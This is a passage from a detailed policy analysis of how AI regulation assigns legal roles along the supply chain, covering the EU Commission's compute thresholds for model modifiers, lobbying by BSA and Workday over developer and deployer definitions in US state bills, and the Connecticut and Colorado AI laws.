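The lab keeps some responsibility if its model poses systemic risk. The Commission explains the test by reasoning that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how a modification above the threshold will change that risk. This implies that a lab should foresee smaller modifications, such as fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards, and cover them in its risk assessment. If the model does not pose systemic risk, the Act gives the lab no general duty to assess risks, so nobody has to assess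 the modified model until a company builds it into a regulated system.

It may also be unclear who made the change. Many customers fine-tune a model through the lab's servers and never hold its weights, the parameters that make up the model. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the lab or the customer counts as the modifier. If the lab does, the change becomes part of its own model's lifecycle, and the lab must keep that model's documentation up to date.

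Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, reads the test as a general presumption within a case-by-case assessment, so the Commission could in principle find that a small modification was significant. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that this will rarely happen, because it says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and then refers to the one-third threshold.

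### What a company above the line takes on

For a model without systemic risk, the new provider's duties cover only its modification. The provider must document what it changed, including new sources of training data. Its copyright policy and public summary of training content need only deal with the data it added. A company outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

The duties are much heavier if the original model poses systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks and meet the duties in Article 55. The consultation text stated that the modifier would have to reassess the whole model, using whatever information it had about the original. The final guidelines omit that statement but do not limit these duties to the modification.

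A company can also become a model's provider without changing the model. If a lab supplies its model outside the EU and clearly rules out its use on the EU market, a firm that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the provider of both the model and the product. The consultation text had no such exception and treated the original developer as the provider even when it supplied the model outside the EU. Like the exit in Article 25, the exception lets a lab move a legal role to its customer by writing a sentence. The customer must then provide documentation and a summary of training content for a model it did not train, which is the kind of duty that worried Cobbe and colleagues.

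### What companies asked for in the consultation

The AI Office consulted from 22 April to 22 May 2025, inviting responses from model makers, downstream firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the consultation was based on a "Preliminary Approach" rather than a draft. Under that approach, a model would have counted as general-purpose from 10^22 operations, and a modifier would have become a provider at a third of that level, whatever the size of the original model. The AI Office thought few modifications were that large.

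BSA (2025), a trade association for business software companies, called the computation line "an arbitrary threshold". It wanted those who modify a model to count as providers only if they significantly increased its core capabilities and risks, and gave the example of a company that adjusts a model to filter emails. The principle is reasonable, but the example is weak, because such an adjustment would almost never take enough computation to reach even the lower line from April.

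Banks responded as users of other companies' models. In its *Consultation Response* (2025), the Association for Financial Markets in Europe asked the Commission to treat fine-tuning as "a business-as-usual Deployer activity". It accepted the 10^22 level for the time being and agreed that computation was the best available measure of a modification, but complained that model makers often don't disclose the figures on which their customers' legal status would depend.

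The most detailed requests are in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned response in the German parliament's lobby register. It supported using computation as the measure temporarily, with capability tests as an optional alternative. Its best argument was against a second trigger in the April text, which would have added the modifier's computation to the original developer's. A small firm that made a minor change to a model trained with just under 10^25 operations could have pushed the total past that threshold and taken on every systemic-risk duty. The response warned that firms might avoid minor safety improvements as a result.

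| Request | Final guidelines | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Count modifiers only if capabilities and risks rise significantly (BSA) | A "significant change" is required, but computation remains the indicator | Movement in the direction asked |
| Treat fine-tuning as ordinary deployer activity (AFME) | No general exemption, but a much higher line for most models | Movement in the direction asked |
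| Drop the combined-computation trigger (unsigned response) | Absent from the rules for modifiers | Movement in the direction asked |
| Stop counting computation used to make synthetic training data (unsigned response) | Still counts towards systemic risk, including for discarded data, unless the data is publicly accessible | Refused request |
| Raise the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 (unsigned response) | Still 10^25 | Refused request |

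The Commission may have kept its own principle rather than adopted BSA's, since the April text already tied the provider role to significant changes. The final wording also covers any significant change, while BSA wanted to count only increases. An annex still uses the combined total, requiring developers who start from existing weights to include the computation used to produce those weights. This can matter for a modifier that is already above the one-third threshold.

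Replacing the fixed threshold with a relative one made the biggest difference, raising the threshold about 600-fold in the worked example. Neither AFME nor the unsigned response asked for this change, and BSA's announcement doesn't mention it, so it counts as unattributed. The Commission said it raised the figure from 10^22 to 10^23 because academic groups and non-profit organisations had trained some of the models used to set the lower figure only for research, and it decided that these did not represent the models the Act should cover.

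All three responses come from industry. Research bodies also took part, as FIZ Karlsruhe, a German information institute, announced in *Regulation of universal AI models* (2025). The industry responses alone do not show whether civil society groups defended the lower thresholds, or how much weight the Commission gave each side.

### The Code of Practice and derived models

Independent experts drafted the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice while the Commission prepared its guidelines. The AI Office counted more than 1,000 stakeholders from industry, civil society, academia and elsewhere who gave input. The count does not show whose comments the experts used.

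The third draft of the code, from March 2025, set rules for modified models based on their behaviour. According to the unsigned response, a company that had signed the code would not have to repeat the safety work on a "safely derived model". The original model had to have gone through the code's risk process, and the modified version could not score higher on any leading benchmark of general capability. The modification also could not weaken existing safeguards or create new systemic risks. This approach can catch a change that takes too little compute to meet the one-third test, but it applies only to companies that already have systemic-risk duties. The response proposed a looser condition that would let the modified model score higher on some benchmarks, as long as it did not do so in most of the relevant categories.

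Hugging Face, which hosts openly published models, found some updates in the third draft promising but called its reduced transparency requirements "concerning for smaller actors". Firms that build on other companies' models depend on that transparency.

### Guidance on the value chain in 2026

In December 2025 the Commission announced it would develop guidelines on value-chain responsibilities during 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). Mayer Brown's survey of new guidance in July 2026 includes no guidance devoted to Article 25, but two other sets of guidelines affect how responsibility passes along the value chain.

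The first is a draft on high-risk classification, which the Commission published for consultation on 19 May 2026. Bird & Bird's *The Commission's Draft High-Risk AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* calls classification the Act's "single most consequential" question. The draft treats a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents its system as broadly applicable and does not exclude those uses. A lab that sells a general chat assistant without such an exclusion would therefore be the provider of a high-risk system. If the lab excludes those uses effectively, a customer can become the provider instead under Article 25.

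This gives labs a strong reason to write exclusions, so it matters more when an exclusion works. The draft requires the provider's documents to describe the intended use unambiguously, so a lab could hardly advertise its assistant to recruiters while ruling out recruitment in its terms. The draft concerns systems, so it does not make a lab that only sells access to a model on its own the provider of a high-risk system.

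In the second set, the final guidelines on transparency of 20 July 2026, the Commission encourages model makers to build suitable measures for marking generated content into their models. The Act requires providers of AI systems to mark this content so that software can detect it, but places no such duty on the makers of the underlying models. Slaughter and May call this "an odd quirk", because firms that build on a model may need its maker's help to mark the output. Model makers' customers are already demanding these measures, and many labs also sell their own systems, so they need a way to mark output anyway.

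## State bills from 2022 to 2025: two roles, and attempts to add more

While the EU negotiated over general-purpose models, American state legislators wrote bills with only two roles, developer and deployer. Most of these bills dealt with discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Colorado enacted one in 2024. Nearly all the others failed, but later bills kept the same two roles.

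### Where the pair came from

BSA, the business software association, used the two terms together before any of these bills existed. It asked the US standards agency NIST to expand on the separate roles of developers and deployers when commenting on a draft of NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST launched the framework in January 2023.

BSA published *AI Developers and Deployers* (2023), a short position paper on the distinction between the two roles, on 16 March 2023. An amended version of AB 331, a bill by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, has the same date. Until then her bill had only declared an intention to legislate on AI. The new text, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 331* (2023), defined both roles. In BSA's paper, developers "design, code, or produce" AI systems, and in the bill, a developer "designs, codes, or produces"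 an automated decision tool.

The two texts use the same three verbs in the same order, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. They appeared on the same day, so neither published version can have been the source of the other. BSA may have shown Bauer-Kahan a draft, BSA may have seen a draft of the bill, or both may have copied a third text. The available evidence is not enough to attribute the change in wording to anyone.

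The official record doesn't settle it either. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2023), described the bill as "author-sponsored" and traced its provisions to the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* of October 2022. Neither BSA nor the human resources software company Workday registered a position. Nineteen trade associations opposed the bill, including several from the technology industry and those of California's bankers, landlords and retailers, whose members would mostly have been deployers. Businesses therefore did not all take the same position, and the companies that liked the definitions were not among the bill's opponents.

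AB 331 would have required both developers and deployers to assess their tools every year. Developers would also have had to tell deployers about a tool's intended uses, known limitations, training data and testing. Deployers would have had to notify the people affected, and only deployers would have been forbidden to use a tool in a discriminatory way.

The March text let anyone sue developers or deployers for any violation. In April the California Legislature narrowed this so that individuals could sue only deployers, and only by proving that discrimination had caused them actual harm. Public attorneys could still sue both. Under that version, a mother rejected in the hiring example could have sued the employer but not the software firm that built the tool. The bill died in committee in February 2024.

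### Workday's model bill

Workday had a direct interest in these definitions because it sells hiring software to employers and would be a developer under all of them. Its policy paper *Towards Trusted Innovation* (June 2023) recommended separate duties for developers and deployers, with a link to BSA's paper, and called AB 331 "a promising benchmark".

AB 331 covered only tools that companies had specifically developed and marketed, or specifically modified, to make a consequential decision or be "a controlling factor" in making one. The bill did not define "controlling factor". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took it to mean that the tool's output must ultimately determine the decision, as when a credit score can outweigh everything else about a loan applicant. Workday singled out this limit on the bill's scope for support, arguing that a tool that replaces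 human judgement can make many more decisions, much faster, than one that informs a person who remains accountable.

A tool that falls below the threshold has neither a developer nor a deployer in the legal sense. If the recruiter in the hiring example reads the ranking and then makes up her own mind, the employer and the software firm can both say that the tool wasn't controlling. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told a reporter that the phrase "creates a loophole that swallows the entire law". Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation added that an employer who claimed the exemption would not even have to tell workers about the tool.

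Their remarks appeared in March 2024 in The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, still the fullest account of the company's involvement. The news site obtained a draft model bill that Workday had marked confidential and shared with lawmakers. It found that bills introduced that January and February in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington contained language closely resembling central elements of the draft. All six included the "controlling factor" limit, with slightly different wording.

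The evidence of influence differs a good deal from state to state:

- **Connecticut.** State senator James Maroney said that Workday executives sent him the model bill and that he considered their ideas. Key language in his bill matched it almost word for word. This is close to the first grade of evidence, adopted wording.
- **Washington.** Representative Clyde Shavers said he had worked on his bill with Workday and other technology companies, and had also spoken to a California legislator. He did not say who supplied which words.
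- **California.** When Bauer-Kahan introduced a successor to AB 331 in February 2024, her press release quoted Workday's Chandler Morse, who said the company was "pleased to have contributed to its development". A Microsoft executive also offered support.
- **Illinois and Rhode Island.** Workday said it had not lobbied on AI governance in either state. Their legislators may simply have copied another state's bill.

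The Record describes the "controlling factor" line as borrowed from Workday's template. That may be true of the 2024 bills, but California's AB 331 had nearly the same line in March 2023, and nobody has published an earlier date for Workday's draft. Workday may have helped write AB 331 without saying so, or it may have liked the bill and based its template on it. Its June 2023 paper is consistent with either explanation.

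A later text comparison supports much of the reporting. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), compared 1,804 state and federal bills with three model bills, sentence by sentence. The researchers counted a bill as highly similar if it had close matches for at least ten of the model's sentences. Nine bills met this test for Workday's model: three from 2023, five from 2024 and one from the first months of 2025. The researchers think press coverage and opposition may partly explain the drop after 2024.

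Connecticut's SB 2 did not meet the test, but an Oklahoma bill that the reporters had missed did. This doesn't contradict Maroney's account, because the method measures how much text two bills share and could miss a single borrowed sentence, even one that determines which tools a law covers. It also can't show who copied whom.

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law also had a template bill. Pham and colleagues found twelve bills highly similar to it, more than they found for Workday's template, although many of the twelve were in Congress and none of those resembling Workday's were. The ACLU is hardly neutral here, since it endorsed a federal bill based on the Lawyers' Committee's text and one of its lawyers had criticised Workday's. Still, the counts suggest that advocacy groups, as well as companies, send legislators finished bills.

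Workday lost control of the California bill. It had endorsed the successor, AB 2930, but changed its position to "support if amended" after later amendments, and Morse told Pluribus News that this was "not an outcome we welcome". The bill stalled on 31 August 2024, when a senator had it moved to the inactive file, according to the California Legislature's record for *Assembly Bill No. 2930* (2024).

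Bauer-Kahan's next attempt had different allies. Her office's *Legislation to be Introduced to Protect Californians from AI-Driven Discrimination* (2025) presented a coalition of labour, consumer protection and technology accountability groups. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1018*, the new bill covered systems that "make or facilitate" a consequential decision. This wording is much wider than "controlling factor" and would cover the recruiter's ranking, so it moved in the direction Workday's critics had asked for. The definition of a developer kept the verbs "designs" and "codes". In September 2025 Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill until 2026 to allow more talks with interested groups and the governor's office, according to her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025).

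### The multistate group and the second wording

Maroney also convened a working group of legislators from many states to keep their AI bills consistent. The Future of Privacy Forum supported the group. He had done the same for data privacy, where other states copied a Connecticut law that The Record calls industry-friendly. A Workday executive presented the company's ideas to the AI group on 1 March 2024.

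Companies had reason to like harmonised bills, and Morse told Maryland lawmakers in October 2023 that without a common model the regulatory strategy could "collapse under its own weight". Legislators had their own reasons. Shavers said he wanted to avoid conflicting rules that companies would struggle to follow, and a part-time legislator with few staff gains a lot from a text that colleagues elsewhere have already argued over. But a company that persuades one sponsor of a shared text may not need to persuade the others.

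Legislators heard the same arguments through the National Conference of State Legislatures, their national association. BSA's *AI Snapshot* (2023), presented there that September, included a slide titled "Developers and Deployers: Distinct Roles". Workday also presented to the association's members on what each role controls.

Maroney's SB 2 failed in 2024 and again in 2025, but it influenced bills in other states. *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, an FPF policy brief (Rice, Lamont and Francis, 2024), describes Colorado's act as closely following SB 2's framework. Bills modeled on SB 2 word the definition of a developer differently from BSA's version. Bills in the Washington State Legislature used both definitions within about a year, first *House Bill 1951* and then a bill in the 2025–26 session.

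| Text | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| BSA, March 2023 | Companies that "design, code, or produce AI systems" | Companies that "use AI systems" |
| California AB 331, March 2023 | Anyone who "designs, codes, or produces an automated decision tool", or substantially modifies an AI system for consequential decisions | Anyone who "uses an automated decision tool to make a consequential decision" |
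| Workday, June 2023 | Those that "design, code, and produce an AI tool" | Those that "operate and use the tool and interact with end users" |
| Washington HB 1951, January 2024 | Anyone who "designs, codes, or produces" an automated decision tool | Anyone who "uses or modifies" such a tool to make a consequential decision |
| Washington, 2025–26 session | A business that "develops, or intentionally and substantially modifies" a high-risk system | A business that puts a high-risk system into use in the state |

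The bills therefore kept BSA's two roles more consistently than its three verbs. The changes in wording made little difference in the hiring example, where the software firm is the developer and the frontier lab has no role under either AB 331 or the later Washington bill. Under AB 331, the lab would have been a developer only if it had made or modified something specifically for consequential decisions. The Washington bill covers systems "designed by its developer" to make such decisions or to be a substantial factor in them.

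Bills continued to differ over how much a tool must contribute to a decision. MultiState reports that a Maryland bill required the output to be the "principal basis" for the decision, while a Massachusetts bill required only that the system "materially influence" it. Bills in Connecticut and Rhode Island excluded some decisions that a human had the opportunity to oversee. A firm selling the same hiring tool in all four states could have been a developer under some of these bills and had no defined role under the others.

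### Who knows what, and who decides what they know

The argument for two roles is that developers and deployers know and control different things. BSA gives the example of a bank that buys an AI system to sort loan applications. The developer knows what data it used to train the system and how the features work. But only the bank meets the applicants and approves or refuses them, so it is better placed to judge whether its lending is fair. BSA concludes that the developer should document the system's purpose, limitations, training data and testing, and that the bank should assess how it uses the system. It compares the two roles to controllers and processors in data protection law.

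This is a sensible way to divide the work. The software firm in the hiring example doesn't know how far down the ranking the employer reads, and the employer can't inspect the training data. If a law required each to document what only the other knows, much of what they wrote would be made up.

Businesses that use AI also argue that they know too little to be held responsible. Trade associations opposing AB 331 said that deployers may lack "knowledge and expertise of the underlying technology", and so could not assess a tool properly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill already required developers to share documentation, and suggested that Bauer-Kahan might require them to share more. That response seems right, because if ignorance excused each company, the applicant would have nobody to complain to. Cobbe and colleagues described this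 gap in their work on supply chains.

A more basic objection is that developers partly choose what they know. Workday wrote in its 2023 paper that developers "may not have access" to their customers' data. In its slides for legislators, it said without qualification that they "don't have insight" into that data or into how customers configure the software. But Workday sells cloud software, and a cloud vendor's access depends largely on its contracts and how it builds the product. With its customers' permission, a vendor serving several hundred employers could compare whom its tool rejects across all of them. No single employer could do that, and a small one may hire too few people for any pattern to show.

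Vendors can have good reasons not to test their tools for discrimination, since applicants' records contain sensitive information and employers may not want a supplier to study their hiring. But some of the proposed wording would have rewarded developers for not testing, because they would have had little to report. AB 331 would have required developers to describe how they had mitigated the risk of discrimination "known to the developer", and BSA wanted them to document "known, likely, and specific high risks". AB 331 limited the problem by also requiring developers to analyse potential adverse impacts on protected groups, and by covering "reasonably foreseeable" risks in other clauses.

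Control also depends on contracts, and Cobbe and colleagues noted that large suppliers can mostly dictate the terms. A small employer cannot negotiate for test results that its vendor doesn't want to give, and AB 331 would have let developers withhold trade secrets. The bill would have required the employer to assess the tool, but the vendor would have decided how much information to share beyond the required minimum.

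Labour and civil rights groups cared more about who checks the companies' work. Scherer objected that these bills let the company that builds or uses a tool carry out its own impact assessment, "with all of the potential conflicts of interest" this creates. He wanted independent audits. Workday considered compulsory audits premature because auditors had no agreed technical criteria or binding professional standards. It cited 23 state attorneys general who had also called for common auditing criteria. This was a fair point in 2023, although a company that sells hiring software has little reason to speed up work on the standards.

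Cody Venzke of the ACLU complained that neither the model nor the bills it inspired gave workers a right to sue. Workday pointed out that California's attorney general and Civil Rights Department would oversee compliance with the 2024 bill, and critics replied that such offices lack the staff, and often the expertise, to do so. The Communications Workers of America, a trade union, warns its members about the "Workday Bills" in its *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026), which lists them as bad legislation.

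The distinction between developers and deployers still justifies giving the two companies different tasks. It is a much weaker reason to excuse either one when the tool discriminates, since the usual way to make a company find something out is to hold it responsible for the result.

### Integrators and distributors

The two-role bills were also hard to apply to chains of three or more companies. When a software firm builds on a lab's model, "developer" could mean either the lab or the firm, although each knows only its own part of the work.

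An early version of Virginia's HB 2094, by Delegate Michelle Maldonado, dealt with this by adding a role called the integrator, a company that builds an AI system into software and sells the software commercially. Integrators would have had duties separate from those of the original developer. In the hiring example, the software firm would be the integrator and would find it harder to claim that it merely passes on someone else's technology.

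Legislators removed the integrator role before the bill reached the governor. MultiState reports the removal but does not attribute it to any company or group. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill in March 2025. He objected to its framework in general, which he considered too rigid for a fast-moving industry and too burdensome for small firms, so the veto does not show what he thought of the integrator role. Maldonado told reporters afterwards that she was "not intimidated, but we also have to be practical". Bloomberg Government's *State Efforts to Regulate AI Hiring Pivot After Trump Pushback* describes sponsors in several states narrowing their bills under pressure from a well-funded industry and from federal threats to override state AI laws.

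In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione's HB 1709 originally included a role for distributors, defined as those who sell AI systems. The role is similar to that of distributors in EU product law. It would cover a consultancy that resells the hiring tool to employers without building or using it. Under a two-role law, that consultancy has no duties, even if it is the only company the employer deals with.

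HB 149, a narrower bill by the same sponsor, replaced HB 1709 and became law in June 2025. It defines developers and deployers but not distributors. It mainly forbids people to develop or deploy AI for certain harmful purposes, such as unlawful discrimination or encouraging self-harm. Fine distinctions between companies matter less under such a law, because the same prohibition covers both the company that builds a system and the one that uses it. The law also requires proof of intent, so it does not address the most common problem in hiring, which is a tool that disadvantages a group unintentionally.

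The integrator role has since gained an influential supporter in BSA. BSA's 2023 paper had two roles, and the 2026 revision, retitled *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, adds the integrator as a third. Integrators are companies that build an AI model into an application for other companies to use, and they may fine-tune or modify the model first. BSA expects them to know about their own changes but to know little directly about how the model was first developed or how customers use the product.

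This describes real supply chains better than the 2023 version did. It might also reduce the duties of some of the companies BSA represents. A software firm that substantially modifies a model for hiring is a developer under AB 331 and the later Washington bill, with all of a developer's duties. BSA would call it an integrator, but the paper does not specify an integrator's duties. A rival that trained its own model and sold an identical hiring tool would still be a developer. Whether the extra role helps job applicants depends on whether a legislature adds the integrator's duties to the developer's or subtracts them from the developer's.

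### What Connecticut enacted in 2026

Connecticut, Maroney's state, passed a law in its third year of trying. The Senate approved SB 5 by 32 votes to 4, according to *Senate Passes Sweeping AI Mandates* (2026) by CBIA, the state's main business association, which complained of "costly new compliance obligations" on employers. Governor Ned Lamont, whose veto threat had stopped the earlier bills, signed it on 27 May. BCLP's *Connecticut's Online Safety Act* suggests that worries about children's online safety, which the act also covers, helped it pass.

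The act keeps the two roles but applies them only to employment. It covers "automated employment-related decision technology". *AI Bill Passes General Assembly; Broad Workforce Bill Follows* (Schwartz, 2026) describes this as any technology that processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score or rank, that is a substantial factor in an employment decision or materially influences one. The deployer is the employer that puts such a tool into use. ArentFox Schiff's *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5* describes developers as the companies that design, build, sell, license or configure the tools.

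A developer that sold, licensed or configured a tool to materially influence employment decisions must give the deployer the information it needs to meet its obligations. From October 2027, the employer must tell people when they are dealing with such a tool, unless this is obvious. Before a decision in which the output is a substantial factor, the employer must also send a written notice naming the tool and explaining what personal data it analyses and how. The developer can take over these notices if its contract with the deployer explicitly says so. This moves work from the customer to the supplier, whereas critics of supplier contracts usually fear the reverse. A parallel bill from the legislature's labour committee, Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Bill No. 435* (2026), also combined a duty to inform with a contract clause, so the arrangement was not simply a concession to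 vendors.

The act did not keep Workday's preferred threshold, "controlling factor". Its wording, "materially influences", covers a ranking that a recruiter reads before making up her own mind, which "controlling factor" might not. The act is closer to Workday's model on enforcement, because only the attorney general can enforce the employment provisions. People can still bring discrimination complaints under existing law, and an employer can no longer cite its use of the tool as a defence to them. The agency or court hearing the complaint may consider whether the employer tested for bias, and how well.

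Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) point out in *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* that the act does not require risk assessments or use the term "algorithmic discrimination". BSA and Workday had both recommended impact assessments for high-risk tools in 2023. The act followed three years of argument over whether companies should be allowed to assess themselves.

In the hiring example, the software firm has had to supply its information since October 2026, and the employer has until October 2027 to prepare its notices. The lab has no duties to either of them under the employment provisions, because it did not sell its model for hiring. It may have duties unrelated to the applicants under a separate part of the same act, which protects whistleblowers at "frontier developers".

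## Colorado's 2024 AI Act and the failed attempts to amend it

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to enact a broad law on AI. The legislature replaced it in 2026, before any of its duties took effect. On 10 April 2024, four weeks before the session ended, Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the state Senate, introduced the original bill, SB 24-205, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). He had worked closely on it with Connecticut's James Maroney, according to *Colorado is first state to pass broad AI legislation* (2024), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC. Lawmakers rewrote the bill twice in those four weeks, changing what the makers of general-purpose models would have had to do.

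### The definitions and duties that passed

The final text, which the Colorado General Assembly passed on 8 May, defined a developer as anyone doing business in Colorado who "develops or intentionally and substantially modifies an artificial intelligence system". A deployer was anyone doing business in the state who used a high-risk system. A system was high-risk if, when deployed, it made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome. A ranking that a recruiter reads before making her own decision would usually meet that test.

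Developers and deployers both had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system. A company that met the Act's specific requirements, and any rules the attorney general made, was presumed to have used reasonable care. The attorney general, who alone could enforce the Act, could try to prove otherwise.

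The developer of a high-risk system had four specific duties:

- give deployers documentation on the system's foreseeable uses, limitations, training data, testing for discrimination and monitoring;
- give them, as far as feasible, what they needed to complete their own impact assessments;
- publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed the risk of discrimination;
- tell the attorney general and known customers about discrimination risks within 90 days of learning that the system had caused discrimination or probably had.

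Deployers had more duties than developers. They had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year, and tell people when a high-risk system was helping to make a decision about them. Someone who received an adverse decision could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Deployers also had to report discrimination to the attorney general. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from some of these duties under certain conditions.

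In the hiring example, the employer is a deployer and the software firm is the developer of a high-risk system. The lab is also a developer, because the definition covered any AI system, but the duties applied only to high-risk systems, so the lab would have them only if its model is one. One could argue that it is, since the test was what a system does when deployed and the model produces the ranking. One could also argue that the employer deploys the software firm's tool, and that the model is only a part of it.

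Even on the first reading, the lab would have had a way to avoid responsibility. A developer's duty of care covered only risks "arising from the intended and contracted uses" of its system, a limit that did not apply to the deployer's duty. A lab whose contracts ruled out hiring decisions could argue that any discrimination in hiring came from a use it had neither intended nor agreed to. Article 25 of the EU Act offers a similar way out, which also depends on a sentence the lab writes itself.

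The Act also listed technologies that did not count as high-risk, including calculators, spreadsheets, and chat tools whose use policy prohibited discriminatory or harmful content. The chat exclusion had almost no legal effect, because it did not apply when the tool made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one, and a tool that did neither was not high-risk in the first place.

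### What counted as a substantial modification

A substantial modification was a deliberate change that created "any new reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination". Changes from a system's continued learning did not count if the deployer had planned for them in its first impact assessment and the technical documentation covered them.

Under the European Commission's one-third test, the software firm would not become a model's provider by fine-tuning it on old job applications to an employer that favoured unbroken careers, because this takes too little computation. In Colorado the same fine-tuning would probably have been a substantial modification, because the firm could foresee that the tool would give mothers lower scores. The Colorado test suits a law about discrimination better, but it is harder to apply, because a company can calculate in advance how much computation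 it will use but must judge which risks are foreseeable.

In unsigned notes on the introduced bill, one critic asked the Senate committee what would happen to a person who merely changes a setting. The example was "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary. Anyone can change it in seconds, with a large effect on the output, so an employee following office instructions might become a developer without knowing it. The introduced text was open to this objection because it counted changes that "potentially" created any new risk. The final wording resolves most of this problem, although an employer that told the hiring tool to give more weight to continuous experience could still have become a developer.

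### Four versions in four weeks

| | Introduced, 10 April | Committee, 24 April | Senate floor, 2 May | Passed, 8 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer makes or substantially modifies | A general-purpose model, a generative system or a high-risk system | A general-purpose model or a high-risk system | Any AI system | Any AI system |
| A system is high-risk because of | What its maker built and marketed it for, or modified it for | What it does when deployed | What it does when deployed | What it does when deployed |
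| Developer's duty of care covers | Foreseeable risks of discrimination | Foreseeable risks of discrimination | Only those from intended and contracted uses | Only those from intended and contracted uses |
| Duties on makers of general-purpose models | Yes | Yes, with an open-source exemption | None | None |

The introduced bill covered systems "specifically developed and marketed" for consequential decisions, much like Workday's model bill. Under that wording, a vendor could keep its product outside the law by describing it as something else. The committee's version prevented this by defining coverage by actual use. The floor version kept that test but brought back the developer's intention as a limit on the duty of care. From 2 May, the developer's intentions and contracts therefore determined how much of the harm from a covered system it had to guard against.

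Later amendments, adopted between 3 and 8 May, mostly helped deployers. Developers now had to describe "reasonably foreseeable uses" and known harmful uses, where the earlier text had required only intended uses. They also had to supply any other information a deployer needed to comply, and could no longer withhold material merely because it was confidential. But the amendments also narrowed the definition of "algorithmic discrimination" to require an unlawful result, where a materially increased risk had previously been enough.

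### When the duties on model makers fell

As introduced, the bill would have required makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a detailed summary of their training content. They would also have had to explain a model's capabilities and limitations to companies building on it. Much of this resembles Article 53 of the EU Act, which the European Parliament had approved the month before.

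The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024), adopted on 24 April, kept these duties and added an exemption for open-source models. The duties were removed on 2 May, when the Senate adopted Rodriguez's own amendment, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Floor Amendment* (2024), which replaced the whole bill. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), a legislative tracker's record, lists no other amendment for that day, and the Colorado General Assembly's text of 2 May no longer defines a general-purpose model. The duty to mark synthetic content was removed at the same time.

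Three sets of objections are on record from the hearing on 24 April. BSA (2024), whose members include Workday and Microsoft, then OpenAI's main partner, wrote to the committee that the section singled out a kind of technology when the bill should focus on risky uses. It recommended "striking this section", as the latest version of the Connecticut bill had done on 23 April. The Consumer Technology Association, which opposed the whole bill, complained that makers of general-purpose models could not list every task their models might perform and might have to reveal design choices to competitors. Logan Cerkovnik, founder of the start-up Thumper.AI, called the bill a de facto ban on releasing open-source models, according to TSS Colorado's *Legislators give first nod to precedent-setting artificial intelligence regulation bill* (2024).

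The section's wording gave little support to the Consumer Technology Association's argument. The section called for the tasks a model was "intended to perform", which a maker knows, and the committee's version let makers withhold trade secrets. Cerkovnik had a better point about the introduced text, because its summary of the duties had no open-source exemption, but the committee amended the bill the same day.

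Byte Back, a privacy law blog, says the deletion was meant to narrow the bill and address stakeholders' concerns, including those raised at the hearing. This is good evidence that objections of this kind mattered, but it is not evidence that BSA's letter was decisive, because Connecticut had already dropped its section and Rodriguez was revising his bill to follow Connecticut's changes. So although BSA got exactly what it asked for, the deletion belongs in the third grade, unattributed change.

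The software firm in the hiring example lost the most. It still had to document the training data of its high-risk system, much of which only the lab knows. The committee's version would have required the lab to give the firm enough information to "comply with the person's obligations" under the Act, but after 2 May the firm had no right to that information. The unsigned notes had warned that small developers build on models from a few very well-funded companies that don't release such data in any useful detail. Lawmakers softened the documentation requirement to "high-level summaries of the type of data". The firm could perhaps write such a summary from public sources, but its quality would depend on what the lab chose to publish.

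### BSA's other requests, and what its critics got

BSA supported much of the bill, including the separate roles, the impact assessments and the lack of a right for individuals to sue. Its letter objected to a duty that appears in the committee's amendment but not in the introduced bill, so BSA must have seen the amendment before the committee voted. The letter is therefore a fairly precise record of what BSA still wanted changed.

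| BSA's request, 24 April | Text passed on 8 May | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strike the section on general-purpose models | Removed on 2 May | Unattributed change |
| Limit consequential decisions to "eligibility for and results in the provision or denial of" a service | "Provision or denial" added, but "cost or terms" kept | Movement in the direction asked |
| Drop the developer's duty to explain how to monitor a system | Kept, and extended to how the system should not be used | Refused request |
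| Drop the duties to report discrimination | Kept | Refused request |
| Write requirements that need no broad rulemaking | Attorney general may still make rules | Refused request |

Without the words "cost or terms", BSA's wording would have covered a system that decided whether to insure someone, but might not have covered one that only set the premium. The list of decisions also became shorter, as criminal justice remedies and essential goods and services were dropped from the introduced definition (Byte Back, 2024). BSA had left both off its own list of areas to focus on, but it hadn't specifically asked for their removal.

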